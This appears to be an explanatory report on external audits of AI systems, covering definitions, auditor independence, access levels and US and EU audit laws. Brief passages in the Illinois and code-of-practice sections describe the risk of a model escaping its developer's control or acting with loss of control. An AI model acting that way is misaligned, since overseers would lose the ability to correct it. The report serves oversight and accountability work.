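# External Audits of AI Systems: How Many There Are, Who Requires Them, How They Work and What They Achieve

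## What an external audit of an algorithm is

In an external audit of an algorithm, people from outside the organisation that builds or uses an automated system examine the system or the organisation and compare what they find with stated expectations. Such systems rank job applicants, set insurance premiums, choose what appears in a social media feed, or answer questions as chatbots. The auditors may be accountants, specialist consultants, university researchers, journalists or civil servants. Writers commonly use "AI audit" and "algorithm audit" interchangeably, since the software ranges from a simple scoring formula to a large language model.

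Companies also test their own software, usually with far better access than any outsider gets. But they have a financial stake in the result, so other people want an outside check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains do.

### What makes an examination an audit

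*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. Later researchers have adopted this definition. The target has to be a particular thing, such as a product, a model or a dataset. A model that researchers train themselves to illustrate a problem does not qualify, but a widely used open-source component can stand in for a commercial product built on it. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as specific as the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A hiring tool that passes 60% of men and 45% of women has a ratio of 0.75, so it falls short. Accountability means that the finding should help somebody make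 a consequential judgement about the system, such as a decision to recall, redesign or ban it.

In Brundage and colleagues' definition, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance, so the audit produces justified confidence. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a definition from a recent MIT Press book that requires a rigorous and systematic evaluation but does not mention independence. He suggests that "evaluation" is the better word when a product team checks its own product.

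A benchmark test scores a system on a fixed set of tasks. Auditors often use benchmarks, but a score becomes an audit finding only when somebody has decided what the system should achieve and intends the result to have consequences. Birhane and colleagues excluded many academic papers on fairness from their survey of audits because the papers did not meet these conditions.

An impact assessment is broader than an audit and typically ends in a ranked list of risks. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have carried out audits commercially, argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that an effective external audit must end in a determination that others can act on, such as pass or fail. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds that a company's own staff usually carry out the impact assessment and use it to reflect on the trade-offs behind a release.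 The distinction is not firm in practice, since the same paper cites the human rights impact assessment of Myanmar that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit organisation in 2018 as an example of a third-party audit.

An audit may lead to certification, but it does not have to. Lam and colleagues cite a model from another field, the US Green Building Council's LEED label, which shows buyers that an outside body has checked a building against a standard. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the software, and they want certificates to lapse when that happens.

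### Who the auditor is, and who pays

A first-party audit is done by the company's own staff, a second-party audit by a contractor the company hires, and a third-party audit by an examiner who has no contract with the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022), a field scan of people and organisations in algorithm auditing, uses these definitions, as does *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of auditing in the European Union. Second- and third-party audits are both external in the everyday sense, because the examiner works outside the company.

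Much of the literature and nearly all of the law use the words differently. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which governs audits of the largest online platforms, defines the auditing organisation as one that the platform "has contracted to perform an independent audit". Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they are under contract to the company. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call hired firms "external" and keep "third-party" for people who work without the company's knowledge or approval, whom they hardly consider auditors.

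| Source | A firm the auditee hires | An outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Second-party | Third-party |
| Raji and colleagues | Often third-party, but arguably not external | External oversight, though not conventionally an audit |
| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | External |
| Farley and Lansang | External | Third-party |
| Lam and colleagues | External, given safeguards against conflicts of interest | A "critical third-party audit", not conventionally an audit |

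Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-authored the first three works in the table, so even one researcher's vocabulary has changed. Raji and colleagues concede that the terminology is uncertain and recommend looking instead at who selects the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see and publish.

The labels reflect a disagreement about what independence should guard against. A hired firm that did not help build the system is independent if the concern is people auditing their own work, but not if the concern is that the auditor wants to be hired again. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, which covers software for hiring and promotion, requires an auditor "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", and a paid firm can meet that requirement. Lam and colleagues accept either no contract or a contract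 with rigorous safeguards, including a ban on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurance. Financial auditors normally work under this kind of contract.

What a study is called can mislead a buyer or a job applicant. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, marketed a study of its product as a "third-party audit". The company had funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

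### Consent and obligation

The auditee's consent is a separate matter from who paid for the audit. A government inspector has no contract with a drug manufacturer and does not need its consent. *The Atlantic* had no contract with Netflix when one of its journalists used automated queries to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on the site, but the company appears not to have minded. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes the case and suggests that Netflix probably welcomed the free publicity for software it was proud of.

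The strongest obligation comes from law. Under Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022), the company behind a very large social network or search engine must undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Where no law applies, a company may promise or commission an audit, as pymetrics did when it hired two academics to read its code and test it on deliberately biased data. Such an arrangement leaves the company with considerable control. Brundage and colleagues report that developers of the most capable AI models can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

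An uninvited audit is done without the company's permission, using only what the public or ordinary users can access. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory used this approach to study whether Facebook's advertising system amplified political misinformation. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, citing breaches of its terms of service. Uninvited auditors choose their own questions and have no obligations to the company, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if the company retaliates. Hired auditors get internal access, but confidentiality agreements often keep them from publishing what they find.

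### What the auditor can see

Auditors can have different levels of access to a system, such as a bank's model for approving loans. With black-box access, the auditor submits applications and sees only whether the model approves or declines them. Grey-box access adds some internal signal, for instance that an applicant scored 0.62 where the bank's cut-off is 0.60. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an application into a score.

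Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take these terms from software security and explain what each kind of access permits. With black-box access, an auditor can run test sets and write inputs by hand to try to provoke a failure. An auditor who can also see the probabilities behind each answer can use them to guide those attempts. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most. It also allows fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further to find out whether it has harmful abilities that it does not normally display. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency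 to Accountability and Back*, note that a white-box auditor typically does not see it.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the least an auditor should accept. It yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and works whatever is inside. Software also suits the method because an auditor can question it repeatedly and see how it would really behave. Casper and colleagues stress the limits. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and can't tell from outside whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The two positions are compatible, because a black-box test can establish that a fault exists but is much weaker evidence that there is none.

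### From housing tests to internet platforms

Testing a system from outside is older than AI. According to Sandvig and colleagues, the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first "audit studies" in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Lecture slides from Penn HCI, a University of Pennsylvania group, trace the practice to Britain in the 1960s, where Parliament mandated oversight for its anti-discrimination legislation.

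In a paired test, two testers with matching stories but different skin colour approach the same landlord or lender, and researchers compare how each is treated. But two people always differ in more than one respect, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly cause it. Correspondence tests avoid both problems by using written applications instead of testers. Researchers write equivalent CVs, randomly assign each a name such as Emily or Lakisha, send them to real employers and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a large enough gap in replies suggests that the name caused it.

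Audit studies don't work if the subjects know about them, so they do without the informed consent that research ethics normally requires. Scholars have tolerated this deception because the evidence is so important, but only within limits. In 2001 a Columbia University business professor sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study customer service. His dean called it an egregious error of judgement, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

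Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They began with an earlier scandal over SABRE, a reservation system owned by American Airlines and used by travel agents. The airline arranged the search results so that its own flights came first, even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern software, because illegal discrimination would not be spelled out in the code and the harm might appear only when the code processed a particular set of data. They thought it made more sense to examine a system's outputs, as the housing testers had done. They sketched five designs, from reading disclosed code to recruiting large numbers of paid users as testers.

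The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, without focusing on any one of them. An online audit can centre on a single company. A study of search engines, for example, is in practice a study of Google, whose market share in some countries reached 98% at the time. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting and to meet organised opposition from the companies under study.

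### The contrast with financial auditing

To most people the word "audit" suggests company accounts, and lawmakers who call for AI audits often have that model in mind. A financial auditor checks a company's statements against existing accounting rules and gives a formal opinion. American legislation on financial audits goes back to the Securities Act of 1933. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has set auditing standards, registered and inspected audit firms, and disciplined auditors for misconduct. Even in financial auditing, many people take a clean opinion as a guarantee against fraud, although auditors have a narrower mandate.

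AI auditors have had no comparable body of rules. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024, and two years later Brundage and colleagues said the standards for working with outside assessors were still at an early stage. Lam and colleagues, who modelled their own procedure on financial auditing, described an industry without agreed standards or official certification bodies. Two competent auditors can therefore ask different questions about the same hiring tool and reach different verdicts.

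A written standard does not solve this problem by itself. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for validating the software that American forensic laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. It finds that five published reports by laboratories on their own use of the software could all pass as compliant, yet all missed goals that the standard's drafters had set. For example, the standard was meant to lead laboratories to restrict their use of the software wherever testing had exposed failures, but none of the reports set such limits. Much of this resulted from undefined terms and from requirements merely to "consider" or "address" a topic. Five reports are a small sample, but courts already treat compliance with this standard as a reason to admit evidence. Critics call this kind of false comfort "audit-washing".

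### What the evidence has to settle

To judge whether external auditing works, we need to know how much of it takes place, how far companies submit to it voluntarily, what methods auditors use, and what changes as a result. Each question needs different evidence. A statute establishes who must undergo an audit, but not how many companies complied or how thorough the audits were. A count of published audits includes academic papers but misses most commissioned work. A published report can describe its method in full, but readers cannot tell from it what the auditor overlooked. To learn that, a researcher has to plant a known fault and see who finds it, under conditions that may differ a good deal from a paid audit with a deadline. Effects are even harder to establish. If a system's error rates fall after an audit, the cause may be the audit, the bad press that followed it, or a routine update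 that was already planned. Researchers can begin to separate these causes only by comparing the system with similar ones that nobody audited.

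## Legal texts and pledges: who must be audited

Only two of the main American and European texts on auditing AI bind companies as of December 2026. New York City requires employers to get an outside audit before they use automated hiring software, and the EU requires the largest online platforms to get one every year. Illinois and the EU have passed further requirements that start in December 2027 or later. Developers of the most capable models have only promised to hire auditors, and until then nobody can fine them if they don't.

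| Regime | Who is covered | Who audits | Who pays | What becomes public | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated hiring or promotion tools | An independent auditor | Not specified | A summary of the results | Enforced since July 2023 | $1,500 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An independent auditing organisation | The platform | The audit report and the platform's response, minus confidential parts | August 2023 for the first platforms | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
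| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, though many may assess themselves | An approved "notified body", where an outside check applies | The provider | A database entry for most listed uses, but not the assessment | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A third party that the developer retains | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
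| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; no developer has to undergo an audit | Registered auditors and designated verification organisations | Normally the auditee | Details about the auditor, but not its findings | Criteria by 1 January 2028, registry by 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies that signed it | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Not specified | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

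The regimes address different harms. New York City's law concerns discrimination, and its auditors compare selection rates across sexes and racial groups. The Illinois law concerns catastrophic risk, and a developer could pass that audit with a model that ranks job applicants unfairly. The White House accord likewise focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. The EU's two laws are broader. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and it sets requirements for accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The Digital Services Act covers risks to fundamental rights, elections and children, among others. California's two laws regulate auditors without singling out one kind of harm.

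Most of these texts require some form of audit and some form of publication of the results, but few require the company to fix what the auditor found.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a "conformity assessment" before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the company carries out the assessment itself, with no outside inspection. Articles 6 and 43 of the Act as adopted determine the procedure.

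1. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, works out whether the system is high-risk. It is if it serves as a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU product law already sends to an outside body. It is also high-risk, as a rule, if its purpose appears in Annex III. That list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The provider may exempt an Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural task, for example, but has to document its reasons. It cannot exempt a system that profiles people.
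2. If the system belongs to a regulated product, the manufacturer follows the procedure in that product's own law, and the outside body checks the AI requirements as well. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside body by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The manufacturer can use that option only if it also follows harmonised standards covering all the AI requirements.
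3. If the system is biometric, such as software that recognises faces or emotions, the provider may assess it internally only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, a certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. Where the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.
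4. In the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider assesses the system itself, with no notified body involved.
5. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database. If it later modifies the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

In the internal procedure, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its design and monitoring of the system match that documentation. A notified body does much the same work from outside, but it can also demand the training and test data and run further tests. If these are not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years. That is a long time, since Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions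 go out of date quickly, but the notified body also periodically checks the provider's quality management.

An employer in New York City that uses software to rank CVs therefore needs an outside auditor, who calculates a few ratios. In the EU, the software's vendor will have to meet a much longer list of requirements but will judge for itself whether it has met them. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to employment and the other self-assessed areas.

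None of this applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to be covered from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date in an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the harmonised standards were late. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market before the relevant date, so some tools now in use may not have to go through the procedure until their makers change the design significantly.

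### External evaluators in the EU code of practice

General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The developer of such a model must evaluate it and try to provoke failures, but Article 55 does not require the developer to involve outside evaluators.

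Companies can voluntarily take on further commitments by signing the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which they can then use to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories undertake to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for these risks, in addition to their own staff.

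A developer can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is if it shows that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found nobody suitable. In that second case, the developer has to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with fewer safeguards.

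Because of these exceptions, a signatory can release a model with no outside evaluation and still follow the code. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, or sign only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Both companies must still comply with the Act, but they can propose other ways of doing so.

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is the first law in the United States to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the earlier frontier laws in California and New York contain no such requirement.

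A company needs an audit if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

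From 1 January 2028 these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they manage such risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The legislature left it to developers to set the thresholds. The company must then comply with its framework, and the auditor reports whether it has "substantially complied". The audit therefore mostly checks whether a company did what it said it would, so a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one that commits to specific limits.

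The Illinois audit covers only compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, and the ban on misleading statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protection of whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. There is some overlap, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Some summaries suggest a broader audit, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations.

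The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor does not need a licence, but it does need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a loose requirement for AI, though a demanding one in financial auditing.

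The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The clause doesn't explicitly include the model, so an auditor who wants to run new tests may have to persuade the developer that the audit can't be done properly without them. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

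Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The attorney general and the agency can ask to see the report, but what they see may also be redacted, so the officials who decide whether to take a company to court may never read the full findings.

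The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must retain an auditor from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first meet the thresholds, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its annual revenue.

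Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed the law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Companies may instead comply through a federal regime that the state agency designates as equivalent. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois, unlike California and New York, accepts a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits.

### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

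Illinois will require audits but will not approve auditors. California will register auditors, but its two laws, which both became final on 9 September 2026, do not require audits.

The enacted wording in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as having expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to publish its findings about any particular company.

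The law also states that developers do not have to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

An early version of the bill gave companies a large incentive to volunteer for certification. If a model certified by a state-approved body had injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. The change makes certification less attractive to developers, but it also avoids giving them legal protection based on an audit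 whose quality nobody can yet judge.

The companion law creates the registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who tests a public chatbot for racial bias probably would not have to register, because the test examines outputs, not internal controls. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, overstates the law's scope by describing it as barring unregistered people from conducting any AI audit.

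Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, and an individual may not look for a job with the auditee during the audit. Someone who held a relevant post at the auditee in the previous 12 months cannot take part. The final law dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors joining the auditee for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession, which will make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. The auditor's report goes to the auditee and must list anything the auditor could not examine. The law does not require anyone to publish the report.

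Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations would be feasible and what it would cost. The commission has to look at licensing only if it recommends a framework. The governor approved the measure, HB 797, on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The commission's deadline was 1 November 2026. The state budget allots the study $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The enacted text leaves the commission free to advise against licensing legislation, although the Transparency Coalition presents the act as an instruction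 to recommend it.

### Promises to the White House

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures, including President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The testing framework connected with the order remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what part, if any, independent auditors play in it.

A more public commitment followed on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

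- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

For its external layer, the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor, so a company could meet the requirement with tests that end in no verdict. As Mascellino describes it, the text does not give the auditor a standard to apply or a right to see particular information, or settle what "independent" means when the company chooses and pays the auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page pact as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive,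 Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which the White House published on 3 December. Its list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports the meeting and the auditor deadline.

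The order of these dates is odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check. There is also no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet its commitment in full by signing a contract on 31 December, even if no audit had begun. Still, outsiders can check in January whether the deadline was met, whereas the September text gave them nothing definite to verify.

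The signatories probably can't use the accord to comply with Illinois law. The state accepts only a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets requirements for incident reporting as well as audits.

In Congress, several bills would go further than the accord. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of proposals, including federal and state bills, executive action and industry plans. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 to address discrimination, would have independent auditors examine algorithms that affect jobs, housing or credit if a preliminary review finds that harm is plausible. The VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have the federal standards institute write guidelines for outside assessors, but companies would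 choose whether to use them. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before they deploy a system, with civil servants doing the examination instead of hired firms. None of the three bills has become law.

### What a company must do after a bad result

The texts differ most in what they require once an auditor has found a problem. Under New York City's audit law, an employer can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must either describe how it will carry them out or explain why it won't and what it will do instead.

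A notified body under the AI Act has more power than the other auditors. If it refuses a certificate that the provider needs, the provider may not put the system on the market. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before reapplying. Notified bodies don't have this power over systems that providers assess themselves. A public authority can order a correction to those systems, but it first has to discover the problem.

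In Illinois the auditor makes recommendations, but the law does not require the developer to adopt them. A bad report could still have consequences, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the auditor's account of a deviation could help the attorney general prove it. But instead of changing its practices, the developer can rewrite the framework to match them, provided the framework still covers the required subjects and the developer publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Readers who want to know whether an audit made a company safer will need to compare successive frameworks as well as the audit reports.

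The White House accord is stricter than the Illinois law on this one point, since the board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors identify. The company's own directors decide whether that happens.

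## Counts of auditors, audits and audit studies

Nobody has a full count of external audits of AI systems, worldwide or for any large country. Researchers have counted the people who work on audits, the firms that sell related services and the academic papers that report audits. But none of these figures shows how many systems outsiders have examined, or what share of the systems in use those represent.

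Audits are hard to count, partly because companies usually keep the ones they commission confidential and most places keep no register of them. Luminos.Law, a law firm that advises large technology companies on AI, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", and Birhane and colleagues could find little public evidence of its effects. California's registry, due in 2029, will list auditors but not their audits. *Code & conduct* (2024), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommends a public register of audits. The institute describes algorithm auditing in the technology sector as uncommon and ad hoc, but gives no figure for the sector as a whole.

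### The 2022 field scan

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini made the first broad attempt to map the field in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed 10 leading figures, and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation on the list. The list includes campaigners, academics and regulators whose work bears on auditing, so fewer than 438 of the people on it are auditors.

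| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| People on the list | 438 |
| Survey responses | 152 |
| Respondents who had taken part in an audit | 56 |
| Of those, contractors hired by the auditee | 16 |
| Of those, outsiders with no contract | 11 |
| Auditors asked for a link to their audit process | 43 |
| Auditors who linked to any documentation | 7 |
| Auditors who linked to audit results | 4 |

Respondents could choose more than one role, so at most 27 of them called themselves external auditors. Most responses came from rich countries, with 90 of the 152 from the United States, 18 from the EU and 16 from the UK. The scan was also done before New York City or the EU required any audits.

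The paper's percentages are easy to misquote because they are based on different groups of respondents. Those on audit methods come from about 46 auditors, and those on what auditors lacked come from 43. The best-known figure, that 95% want the law to require audits, comes from all 152 respondents, 96 of whom had never taken part in an audit. The paper's recommendations nevertheless present this as the view of auditors.

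Of the auditors, 77% said they assess a system's accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, while 51% check whether people harmed by the system can report the harm. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Another 38% used none of the ready-made tools the survey named, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which calculates fairness statistics. Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, explained that a system cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, so someone has to make an ethical choice between them. A catalogue of audit tools is a poor guide to how much auditing goes on, because some auditors don't use the tools and a company can run them on its own product without an outside auditor.

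Several auditors said they sent no links because of client confidentiality, and Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. The share of audits that become public can't be estimated from the 4 auditors out of 43 who sent links, because an auditor who sent none may have done one audit or fifty, and may not have had time to look for a document.

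Respondents ranked a legal requirement for audits first among 13 possible measures, and formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom. Of the respondents, 53% wanted the requirement to cover only high-stakes systems and 42% wanted it to cover all AI systems. Mandatory disclosure of results had the support of 82%, though about half of those would accept disclosure of only the key metrics. Support for a legal requirement was so high that it must have included nearly all the respondents who had never audited anything, so auditors' commercial interest in a law that obliges companies to hire them can't fully explain it.

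The auditors said the main barriers to their work were companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost. Liz O'Sullivan, of the audit firm Parity, said many corporate legal teams believe they are safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. Interviewees in a later Ada Lovelace Institute study also thought companies had too little incentive to seek outside checks without regulation and legal liability, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. These accounts suggest voluntary audits are fairly rare, but the accounts come from people who sell or study audits, not from a sample of companies.

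Even an exact count of audits would not show what happened after them. In the field scan, 28 of 43 auditors had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that nobody carried out.

### Firms that sell AI assurance in the UK

The British government has produced the most detailed figures on the industry. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supply "AI assurance" in the UK and employ 12,572 people. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the underlying analysis.

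Assurance is a much wider category than auditing. It covers consulting, training and advice on internal procedures, as well as technical tools for testing AI systems. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, describes services that range from light-touch advice to a check of a system's entire life cycle. The 524 firms fall into four groups:

- 225 AI developers;
- 182 diversified firms, which sell other services too;
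- 84 specialised assurance companies;
- 33 "in-house adopters" of AI.

Nearly half of the firms therefore build AI or use it themselves. DSIT doesn't say what share of the 524 sells audits. If all 84 specialists sold them and no other firm did, the share would be 16%. But some specialists may sell only software or training, and some diversified firms may do audits, so the real share could be lower or higher.

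The headline figure of £1.01 billion is gross value added, not revenue. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy to produce it. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the total. Estimating the number of audits from these sums would require knowing what an audit costs and how much of the money came from other services.

DSIT also notes that a 2023 government study found only 17 specialised firms. The industry has probably grown, but that study covered the whole AI sector, so part of the increase may come from a more thorough search. A separate survey of 1,347 business leaders found that 94% were familiar with compliance audits and 62% with bias audits. These figures don't measure how many had paid for an audit.

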